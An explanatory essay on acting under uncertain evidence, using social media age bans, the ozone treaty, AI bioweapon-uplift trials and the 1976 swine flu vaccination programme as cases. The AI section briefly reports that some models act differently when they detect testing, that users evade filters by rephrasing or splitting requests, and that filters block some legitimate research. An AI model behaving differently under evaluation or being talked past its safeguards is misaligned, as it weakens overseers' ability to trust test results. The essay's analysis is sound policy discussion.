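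Some harms are easy to trace to the platforms without statistical analysis. In an Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances there in the previous week. In 2022, Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents suffer such harms every year.

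They still overstate one of the numbers by applying the 13 percent rate to all 39 million American social media users aged 10 to 19, which they say gives 5.7 million victims a week. The correct product is 5.1 million, and the rate applied only to Instagram users aged 13 to 15. By their own population figures, about 13 million Americans are that age, so even if all of them used Instagram, the number would be about 1.7 million. That is about 30 percent of the published figure, but still a very large number of children.

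### Where researchers agree

Capraro, Globig and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to judge 26 common claims for *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use*. The project's abstract, published as *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, reports that a large majority agreed that adolescent mental health has declined in several Western countries and that heavy use of smartphones and social media can cause sleep problems. They agreed only that such use is correlated with attention problems and addictive behaviour, and they considered the evidence for policies such as age limits preliminary. Rausch is one of the authors, so the statement is not the work of sceptics alone, but its conclusions are much weaker than those of his own paper with Haidt.

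Mansfield (2025) quotes the National Academies' conclusion that published research does not show that social media "causes changes in adolescent health at the population level". Expert bodies may disagree partly because they read different research. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that less than 1 percent of the reports' sources overlapped.

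### Australia's minimum age of 16

On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

In January the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published its first figures in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), covering the first half of December. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner commenced evaluation of Social Media Minimum Age* puts the number of young people affected at about 1.2 million, or roughly four accounts each. Many of these accounts were probably duplicates or unused, so the total is a poor measure of how many children had left.

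Surveys of the children themselves found much less change. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the regulator eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
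| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Half the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change, and 65 percent of the children said the law had not affected them.

The survey could not have shown that social media was never the problem, though opponents of the law could cite the unchanged wellbeing as evidence of that. The share of children with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points. If every child who gave up an account gained 0.22 standard deviations, as in the trials, the average across all the children would rise by about 0.02. The smallest change eSafety reported as statistically significant was 0.09, so the survey would probably have found no change even if Haidt were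 right about the harm.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over it. They found no clear difference in use at the age limit, but they had designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use and could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law cut daily use by about 18 points, though the groups were small and the difference could be chance. The sample also came mostly from one state, as BMJ Group points out in its summary.

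A newer and smaller study had similar results. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), 57 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had lost an account by July 2026, but 105 had kept or created one, so at least 26 had done both. The teenagers' daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024.

The government has responded by trying to enforce the law more strictly. In June it proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the regulator was preparing a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube but had not filed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Meta says it has removed more than 750,000 accounts, and it wants app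 stores or operating systems to check ages instead. That would shift much of the burden to Apple and Google, but a single check might be harder to evade than ten separate ones.

### Laws and rulings elsewhere

Other governments have moved ahead without waiting for the Australian results. In June 2026 the British government announced its own ban for under-16s. The University of Oxford (2026) says legislation is due in Parliament by the end of the year and the first restrictions could apply from spring 2027. The plan also sets a minimum age of 18 for romantic and sexual AI chatbots. France's National Assembly has passed a bill setting the age limit at 15, and Barnes and colleagues list Denmark, Spain, Poland, Slovenia and Malaysia among the countries considering similar laws. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Greece, Norway and Türkiye.

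A US jury found Meta and Google liable in 2026 for harming young users' mental health, according to WellBeing International's summary of the *World Happiness Report*. A civil jury decides whether a company probably harmed the people who sued it, and it can find that the company did even if the average user is unharmed. The verdict therefore supports the claim that some users suffer badly more than it supports Haidt's claim about whole populations.

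### A ban for everyone or narrower rules

Haidt and Rausch want readers to ask only whether social media is probably unsafe, as a civil court would, because wrongly restricting it would just make children wait a few years. If a mistaken restriction did so much less harm than a mistaken failure to restrict, a probability far below 50 percent would justify acting. But a ban would also take support away from teenagers who get it from online friends. How much of that loss is justified depends on how the harm from social media is distributed.

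Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 teenagers each lose a full standard deviation and the other 950 lose nothing. A perfectly enforced ban protects all 50 and restricts 950 for no benefit. In the first three months of Australia's ban, the number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth. A ban enforced that well would protect about 10 of the 50, and perhaps fewer, since the heaviest users have the most reason to get round it. Suppose instead that doctors or schools had a questionnaire that identified 80 percent of the vulnerable teenagers and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. Offering help to everyone it flagged would reach 40 of the 50 and trouble 95 others. That looks much better than either ban, but nobody has shown that a questionnaire can predict harm this accurately, and some of those flagged would refuse help.

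If the harm is small and evenly spread, no group stands out to target, so only a rule for everyone can reduce it. Each teenager would gain about a third of a point, and even a slight loss of friendship or fun could outweigh that.

The best argument for a general ban is that the harm comes from everybody being online together. If so, a vulnerable girl who quits alone may be no better off, and helping her individually won't work. Bursztyn's students wanted to quit if everyone else did too. The Australian survey offers some early support: 36 percent of children now think that those without social media are missing out, down from 43 percent. One child aged 13 to 15 told eSafety that they felt less left out because more friends had no social media. Attitudes changed more than behaviour, though, and the publicity around the law may explain the change.

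Sceptics can argue that school matters more than social media. CommBox's summary of the *World Happiness Report 2026* reports that, for girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school goes with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use. But this is also a correlation, and girls may feel that they belong because they are happy, so anyone who rejects Haidt's surveys for that reason has to reject this comparison too.

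Rules about particular features can protect vulnerable children without anyone having to identify them. A platform could stop adults from messaging children they don't know, or stop recommending videos about self-harm, and this would protect 16-year-olds as well as 12-year-olds. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, acknowledged in an internal presentation that the app's sharing tools let drug dealers reach teenagers they would never otherwise meet. When a company has itself identified how its product leads to a harm, closing that route is an inexpensive response with strong evidence behind it, whether or not social media causes depression. LifeLab, a programme at the University of Southampton, found that 81 percent of its survey respondents supported restrictions on features and 46 percent supported a minimum age for signing up.

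The case for regulating specific features to reduce depression and anxiety is weaker than it looks. Nearly all the experiments changed how long people used social media, not how it worked, so researchers don't know whether the damage comes from recommended videos, public counts of likes, lost sleep or something else. Platforms could find out by switching off one feature at a time for random groups of users, and they have enough users for the tests to detect harm to one in 20. They already run such tests constantly for commercial purposes, so a legal duty to run some for safety and publish the results would add little cost.

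## Acting now or waiting for evidence

Even if platforms had to test their features for harm, someone would still have to decide what to do until the results arrived. The formula for the action threshold includes only two options, acting now or never acting, but it is often possible to find out more and then decide.

Suppose a threat has a 50 percent chance of being real, would do $100 million of harm if it is, and would cost $40 million to prevent. Ignoring it would cost $50 million on average, so acting now is better than doing nothing. Now suppose a $2 million study would show whether the threat is real, but $10 million of the harm would occur before the results arrived. If the threat is imaginary, waiting costs only the $2 million for the study. If it is real, waiting costs $52 million: $2 million for the study, $10 million of harm and $40 million for prevention. Waiting costs $27 million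 on average, compared with $40 million for acting now.

If 60 of the harm would occur during the wait, waiting has an expected cost of 52, which is worse than ignoring the threat altogether. Waiting breaks even with acting now when that harm is 36. An instant, free answer would save 20 on average, because half the time it would show that nobody needs to spend the 40. The study costs 2, which leaves a saving of 18, and the delay adds an expected cost of half the harm that would occur during the wait, so 36 of harm cancels the saving.

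The study can be worth doing even when the probability of harm is well below the usual threshold for acting, which is 40 percent in this example. If 10 units of the harm occur during the wait, studying first gives the lowest expected loss for any probability between 4 and 76 percent. But real studies rarely settle the question. If this one gave the wrong answer one time in five, waiting would lead to an average loss of 36, only slightly less than acting now.

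### Choices that nobody can undo

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to choices that nobody can undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. The owner of a piece of land can develop it now or keep it as it is and choose again later, after learning what each use is worth. Development is permanent. If K is the future benefit of keeping the land and D the future benefit of developing it, the value of being able to wait and learn is

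average of max(K, D) − max(average of K, average of D)

The first term is what the owner can expect by choosing after the facts are in, and it is never smaller than the second, which is what they can expect by choosing now.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through the example of a forest whose plants may prove very valuable. If they do, keeping the forest yields 320 in total. If they don't, keeping it yields 60, and clearing it later yields 140. At even odds, keeping the forest has an expected value of 190 if the decision is permanent, but 230 if the owner can wait to learn about the plants and then decide. Clearing it today is therefore worthwhile only if it yields more than 230. An analyst who ignores the chance to learn will use 190 instead, and so approve some clearing that isn't worth it.

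Irreversibility is an argument for caution about new technologies, but it also counts against costly precautions. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that money spent on controlling pollution is often as irrecoverable as the damage. In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and stops 300,000 tons of pollution a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal chances. By the ordinary calculation, adopting the policy now is worth $500 million more than it costs. Waiting ten years to decide is better by another $87 million, because there is an even chance that the policy will turn out not to be worth its cost.

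That result assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant breaks down each year. If only 1 percent does, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million. Waiting is much better if the harm per ton will turn out to be either $0 or $40, even though the average is the same. In the $40 case society adopts the policy whether or not it waits, so only the $0 case affects the value of waiting. This assumes the policy would still work after ten years, which would not be true for some of the disasters that worried Weitzman.

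Waiting is also useless unless somebody learns something in the meantime. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whatever people decide. That didn't happen with leaded petrol. Almost nobody independent of the industry was looking for evidence, so regulators learned little in four decades of waiting. Even where people do learn, the value of waiting can be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

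### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In the example, this means the price of prevention rises during the wait. Suppose only 10 of the harm occurs before the study is finished, but by then prevention costs 70 instead of 40. Waiting now costs 42 on average, slightly more than the 40 for acting at once. The two options would cost the same if later prevention cost 66. A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 would have disrupted a two-year-old business. By 1973 car makers had designed engines for the fuel and refiners had built their plants to make it.

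Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point in their report to the governor of California, using the early history of the internet to argue that first choices about design and governance can shape a system for decades. But the dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Scientists sometimes understand a harm early, and governments can sometimes remove an established technology quickly. Both happened with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

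### The ozone layer

A team led by Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, in 1928. They don't burn and hardly react with anything, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower air destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees the chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

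Before the warning about CFCs, people had feared in 1970 and 1971 that supersonic airliners such as Concorde would harm the ozone layer, according to the chronology *Ozone and CFC's*. When the CFC warning came, no one had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs. Governments made their main decisions knowing much less than they later did.

| When | What scientists knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
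| 1974 | A theory based on laboratory chemistry | Nothing yet |
| 1978 | The theory had survived review, but nobody had measured a loss | The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols |
| 1979 to 1984 | Forecasts of the eventual loss kept changing | The European Community agreed a voluntary limit on production |
| 1985 | Spring ozone over an Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, for unknown reasons | Twenty nations signed a convention to cooperate |
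| September 1987 | CFCs were the main suspect in the Antarctic | The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s |
| 1989 to 1992 | CFCs were the established cause | Governments agreed to end production, by 1996 in rich countries |

Spray cans accounted for about half of CFC use, but banning CFCs in them was cheap because other propellants and simple pumps could replace the gas. A cheap response needs less evidence, so an unconfirmed theory was enough to justify the ban. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foams, and the industry resisted restrictions on those uses. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. Kehoe had made nearly the same offer for leaded petrol fifty years earlier. DuPont largely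 gave up its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation had faded.

The sceptics had some evidence on their side. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 7 percent. It raised the forecast to about 16 percent in 1979, then cut it to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Ten years of research had not settled the estimate, and someone who had waited for the science might reasonably have relaxed just before the worst news arrived.

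In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone above their station was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted it, because chemists had not known that reactions on ice clouds in the polar stratosphere would free so much chlorine. The evidence came from a simple instrument that the survey had kept running since the 1950s, which is a good argument for cheap monitoring of things that seem to be fine.

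The diplomats in Montreal did not rely on the Antarctic ozone hole, because nobody had yet proved its cause. The aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine from CFCs came out a few weeks after they signed. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, keeping a promise it had made 13 years earlier.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) describes the treaty as an immediate global response to Molina and Rowland's warning, although it came 13 years later. Mégie (2006) gives a more accurate account, crediting governments with adopting strict rules while the uncertainty was still large but arguing that earlier rules could have prevented the problem or shortened it at modest extra cost. The two most common CFCs break down at roughly 2 percent and 1 percent a year, the same two rates as in Pindyck's example. With pollutants that last this long, a delay of a few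 years can determine whether waiting is worthwhile.

In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected the damage already done to the ozone layer to cause thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years. Around 1990, Farman had written in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end was in sight with nobody dead or harmed, though "by good fortune rather than good judgement". He was probably too optimistic about the harm, but he was right that luck had played a part. If the forecast of a 2 to 4 percent ozone loss had been the best evidence available in 1987, a treaty would have been much harder to get.

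Andersen and Clubb observe in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* that policymakers often respond to an early warning only once somebody has estimated what doing nothing would cost. For ozone, the good estimates came decades after the warning. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year, and found that two thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. This exaggerates what the Montreal Protocol achieved, because governments would surely have acted when people began to burn within minutes in the midday sun. A later simulation of the recent past, where the assumption of unchecked growth matters less, found that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013.

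The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The United Nations assessment published in January 2023 projected that it would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty. NASA ranked the 2025 hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, though its size varies considerably with each year's weather. Undoing the harm will have taken nearly eighty years, even though governments acted fairly early compared with their response to leaded petrol.

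### AI and biological weapons

People worry that a chatbot could give an untrained person help with biological weapons that previously only an expert could give. The harm could be enormous, and nobody could reverse it. But experiments could partly answer whether AI helps enough to matter, so waiting for a study might be worthwhile in this case.

In the usual experiment, researchers give some people an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early trials found small effects or none, and that chance could generally explain the differences. The trials had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and better models soon made the results out of date. Most trials tested planning on paper, which is a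 different skill from working in a laboratory.

In 2025 three leading AI companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for clear evidence that the models were dangerous. By then OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of the experts in one test of solving virology laboratory problems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because, it said, its tests had not shown that the model had reached the danger level but could not rule it out. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as highly capable for the same reason, and Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert. The safeguards were mostly filters on what users ask and what the model answers.

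The companies acted because they couldn't rule out harm, which resembles the rule Touart wanted for leaded petrol. His rule would have kept the product off the market, while the companies sold their models with filters. The filters block some questions from people doing ordinary medical research, but this does far less harm than withholding the models would.

### What the trials found

The largest laboratory trial so far of whether AI helps novices do biology took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. A randomly chosen half could use the best AI models available at the time, with the safety filters off, while the other half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2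 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, so they overestimated both how much AI would help and how easily beginners could do the work. This clearly supports the view that the danger is exaggerated.

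The trial was too small to rule out that AI helped. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so it had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that the models of that summer helped modestly, and a very large effect is unlikely.

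Results from computer-based tests look quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, uses the term "real uplift" only for help in the laboratory. A warning based only on the computer results would overstate what a beginner can do in practice.

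The gap may be closing, though. Many people had explained the 2025 result by arguing that laboratory work depends on practical know-how that no chatbot can teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models released in 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of the obstacle, the trial measured a weakness that companies have since been fixing, and its result will not stay reassuring.

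Real attackers may also not be beginners. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that no law required the company to act. "Could support" is a weak phrase, since much legitimate research could too, and Anthropic gains when people think its models are powerful. But the cases involve trained people, and the trials with beginners did not test such people. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still describes the evidence on catastrophic risks as coming mainly from capability tests and expert judgement.

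A trial of this kind measures how much AI multiplies the risk, but nobody knows how large the risk is without AI. Suppose the chance that untrained people cause a million deaths this way is 1 in 10,000 a year without AI. A multiplier of 1.4 adds 0.4 in 10,000, and at $10 million a life, preventing that added risk is worth $400 million a year. Filters that removed half of it would be worth $200 million a year, a bargain at $50 million. If the original chance is 1 in 10 million, the same filters are worth only $200,000 a year. Better trials will not show which estimate is right, because the original chance depends on how many people want to cause such deaths and what else stops them.

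### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The dispute over evidence-based AI policy is largely about which mistake would be worse.

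Evidence about biological threats comes slowly. Treaties and security laws limit what researchers can test, so they use harmless substitutes. They may also have to keep results secret, and governments classify much of what they know. Hong and colleagues published a trial in February 2026 that had ended the previous August, and OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-5, before the participants had finished. In the worked example, one study settled the question, but here researchers need to repeat their studies as the models change, which costs more and leaves a gap in the evidence each time.

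AI models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence than it was a few years ago.

The choice is less stark than "dilemma" suggests. Suppose 60 of the harm would occur during the wait, so waiting costs 52 and acting now costs 40. Now add a temporary safeguard that costs 3 and prevents 80 percent of the harm during the wait. Waiting with the safeguard costs 31, less than either of the other options. The companies did roughly this with their filters in 2025, and it is better than choosing between a ban and nothing. The safeguard has to work, though, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get round the filters by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

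### Rules that wait for a capability

Another option is to agree now on what to do if evidence of danger appears later. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer names an ability that would make its model dangerous, such as giving a beginner substantial help in making a weapon. The developer tests each new model for that ability and promises specific measures if the model has it, from stronger filters to withholding the model. Twelve companies published or updated such commitments in 2025. Most are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

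A rule that requires measures only once an ability appears is attractive because people who disagree about the threat can still agree on it. Suppose the measures cost 40. A sceptic who thinks the ability has a 5 percent chance of appearing expects to pay 2, and somebody who thinks the chance is 80 percent expects to pay 32. Both can accept the rule if they agree that the measures would be worth it once the ability exists. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that governments be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as the level at which it is set.

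That advice already looks sound. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers can now get better results by using more computing power when the model answers. A rule that measures only training can miss a model that has become dangerous in this way.

The most awkward objection to a conditional rule is that it depends on the evidence that was missing in the first place. If tests can't show reliably whether a model has an ability, the rule may never take effect, or it may take effect for harmless models. In 2025 the companies responded by acting when they could not rule the ability out, which prevents missed threats but causes false alarms. This approach also has no clear limit, because there is nearly always something a company can't rule out.

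A trigger also has to leave time to respond. If testing a model takes three months and building the safeguards takes another six, the trigger has to be set at least nine months of progress short of the point of danger. This is difficult because nobody can predict what nine months of progress will bring.

Developers mostly choose the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results themselves. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A company that delays a model to test it longer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some companies also judge a new model only by how much risk it adds to what is already available. This is reasonable for one release, since a model that adds no risk does no harm. But if every company does this, each release can add a little risk, and the total can grow a great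 deal without any company crossing its threshold. The remedy is to measure against a fixed starting point, such as a person with only the internet, as the trials do.

Conditional rules work best for models that stay on the developer's own computers. If a trial next spring shows that such a model helps beginners much more than expected, the developer can add a filter the same week. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't call back the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. Specialised biological tools are a particular worry, because one survey of 375 found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. Publishing the weights is the kind of step Arrow and Fisher had in mind, so it should require stronger evidence of safety than selling access to the same model.

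## When the response does harm

Precautions can be as hard to reverse as the technologies they guard against. A vaccine can't be removed after it is injected, and people may never return to a town that was evacuated for years. Planners in a hurry may count only the money a response requires and overlook countervailing harm, which is the harm the response itself does. American health officials largely did this in 1976, when they set out to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

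### Fort Dix and the fear of 1918

In January 1976 flu broke out among new recruits at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey. Most had that winter's ordinary strain, but *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) describes 13 soldiers who fell ill with a virus like one found in pigs, one of whom died. None of the nine whom investigators interviewed had been near a pig, so the virus was passing from person to person. Blood tests suggested it had infected about 230 recruits.

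Experts had several reasons to worry. They believed a swine-type virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, many of them healthy young adults. Few people under 50 had antibodies to it. The last two new types of flu virus, in 1957 and 1968, had both caused pandemics. Many specialists thought pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years, so the next was due around 1979. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had set out this theory in the New York Times the same week that the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the new virus.

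The theory that influenza pandemics come at regular intervals was wrong. In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006), Dowdle, who ran the CDC's virus laboratory in 1976, points out that the theory counted a 1947 epidemic whose virus was not a new type. The paper gives the actual gaps between pandemics since 1890 as 28, 39 and 11 years.

There was also evidence that the outbreak was over. The swine virus had vanished from Fort Dix in February, and investigators never found it spreading anywhere else.

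The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an official study of the programme, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody gave a figure aloud. Few expected an epidemic to be severe. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memorandum calling a widespread epidemic a "strong possibility". Five days after the meeting, the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and an official told him it was unknown. That same day Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976", twice the American death toll of 1918. Later that spring, 15 experts anonymously put the chance of further outbreaks at 10 percent. They expected any epidemic to resemble those of 1957 and 1968.

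### The option that was missing

Sencer's memorandum gave the government four choices.

| Option | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| No action | Leave vaccine makers and the public to decide for themselves |
| Minimum response | Ask for enough vaccine for everyone, buy part of it, and urge people to see their doctors |
| Government programme | Buy vaccine for everyone and give it through public clinics |
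| Combined approach | Buy vaccine for everyone and give it through public clinics and private doctors |

He recommended the combined approach, which would cost $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg think he presented the other three options so that they would be rejected. On 24 March President Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

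The four options did not include making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had raised this at the meeting on 10 March. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into people's bodies, especially when vaccinating 200 million people. He asked what evidence would make the government switch from vaccinating to stockpiling, but nobody answered him.

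Sencer's staff had already dismissed the idea of making the vaccine and storing it. A vaccine takes about two weeks to protect, while flu makes people ill within days of infection, and air travellers could carry it across the country before clinics opened. Officials also feared being blamed. One imagined the public learning after a pandemic that the government had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator".

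Past pandemics supported the argument about speed. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, explains that in both 1957 and 1968 the pandemic peaked before any country had vaccinated enough people to protect its population. In April 1976 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised governments to wait and see. Dehner argues that this policy would have repeated those failures if a pandemic had come. He says the WHO gave this advice partly because few countries could make much vaccine, so its caution was weaker evidence of a small danger than it seemed.

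A delay matters more when the virus spreads quickly. Suppose doctors notice 100 cases, each case infects others about three days later, and it takes eight weeks to vaccinate the country. If each person infects 1.8 others, a typical estimate for 1918 and 1968, the 100 cases grow to about 6 million in those eight weeks, and the stockpile arrives too late for many people. If each person infects 1.2 others, the figure that *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* gives for Fort Dix, the 100 cases grow to about 3,000, and the stockpile works well. The Fort Dix figure came from crowded barracks, so the virus probably spread more slowly outside them. But nobody knew these numbers in March 1976, and a virus can adapt to spread more easily.

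Some sceptical state officials later said they would have needed roughly eight weeks. Alexander expected people to hurry once the threat was visible, so that an outbreak in Denver would prompt people in Seattle to get vaccinated. The actual programme was much slower. Its planners had hoped to reach 213 million people in three months, but Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, report that it reached 45 million in ten weeks, a pace at which the whole country would have taken 47 weeks. Other counts are nearer 40 million. With no flu spreading, people had little reason to queue, so the programme's pace is weak evidence of how fast they would have come in an epidemic.

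### The vaccinations

The trouble started before vaccinations began in October. Trials showed that children would need two doses. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, who would not release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for injuries.

By December doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people. In this rare disorder the immune system attacks the nerves, causing weakness or paralysis, but most patients recover. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed it. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 cases nationwide from October to January, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. After allowing for cases that would have happened anyway, the researchers estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly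 400 people. About 30 people died, according to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *Swine flu of 1976* (2009). More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that settlements and legal costs of about $100 million nearly doubled the cost of the programme.

Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, still think it was right to err on the side of overreaction. They describe the risk of unnecessary costs in a mass vaccination as minimal and cite the $137 million budget, which leaves out the lawsuits and the injuries. Reuel Stallones, one of the 1976 advisers, also left these out when he explained his reasoning with a four-cell grid of pandemic or no pandemic, programme or no programme. He saw avoidable harm only in a pandemic without a programme. He counted a programme without a pandemic, which is what happened, as good public health.

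### Wrong or only unlucky

The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Fineberg told the WHO's Bulletin that advising someone not to insure a house is foolish, even though the advice will usually turn out to be right because most houses don't burn down. The comparison is fair except that it leaves out the risk of paralysis from the vaccine.

The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. Suppose vaccinating everyone in advance would have prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic. At the experts' 10 percent chance of a pandemic, vaccination would have saved 1,650 lives on average. At the rate of vaccine deaths actually seen, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 140. By this rough estimate, vaccinating was much better than doing nothing, and it was still better at a 2 percent chance, where it would have saved 330 lives on average.

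Stockpiling is a closer alternative to vaccinating in advance. Suppose a stockpile released after the virus appeared would have prevented only 20 percent of the deaths. Vaccinating in advance would then save 9,900 more people than the stockpile would if a pandemic came, and kill 140 with no benefit if it didn't. Vaccinating is the better choice if the chance of a pandemic is above about 1.4 percent. If these guesses are roughly accurate, Sencer was right in March to prefer vaccination to a stockpile, given the advisers' odds.

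By October, nobody had seen the virus spread anywhere for eight months, including the southern hemisphere's winter. If a pandemic virus had a 90 percent chance of being seen spreading by then, the chance of a pandemic had fallen from 10 percent to about 1 percent, and the vaccine should have stayed in storage. If it had only a 50 percent chance of being seen, the chance of a pandemic was still about 5 percent, and vaccinating was right. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, supports the higher estimate, because flu normally fades in summer and returns in winter. But he also notes that flu spread rapidly round the world in the spring of 1918, so the lack of spread in 1976 was somewhat reassuring.

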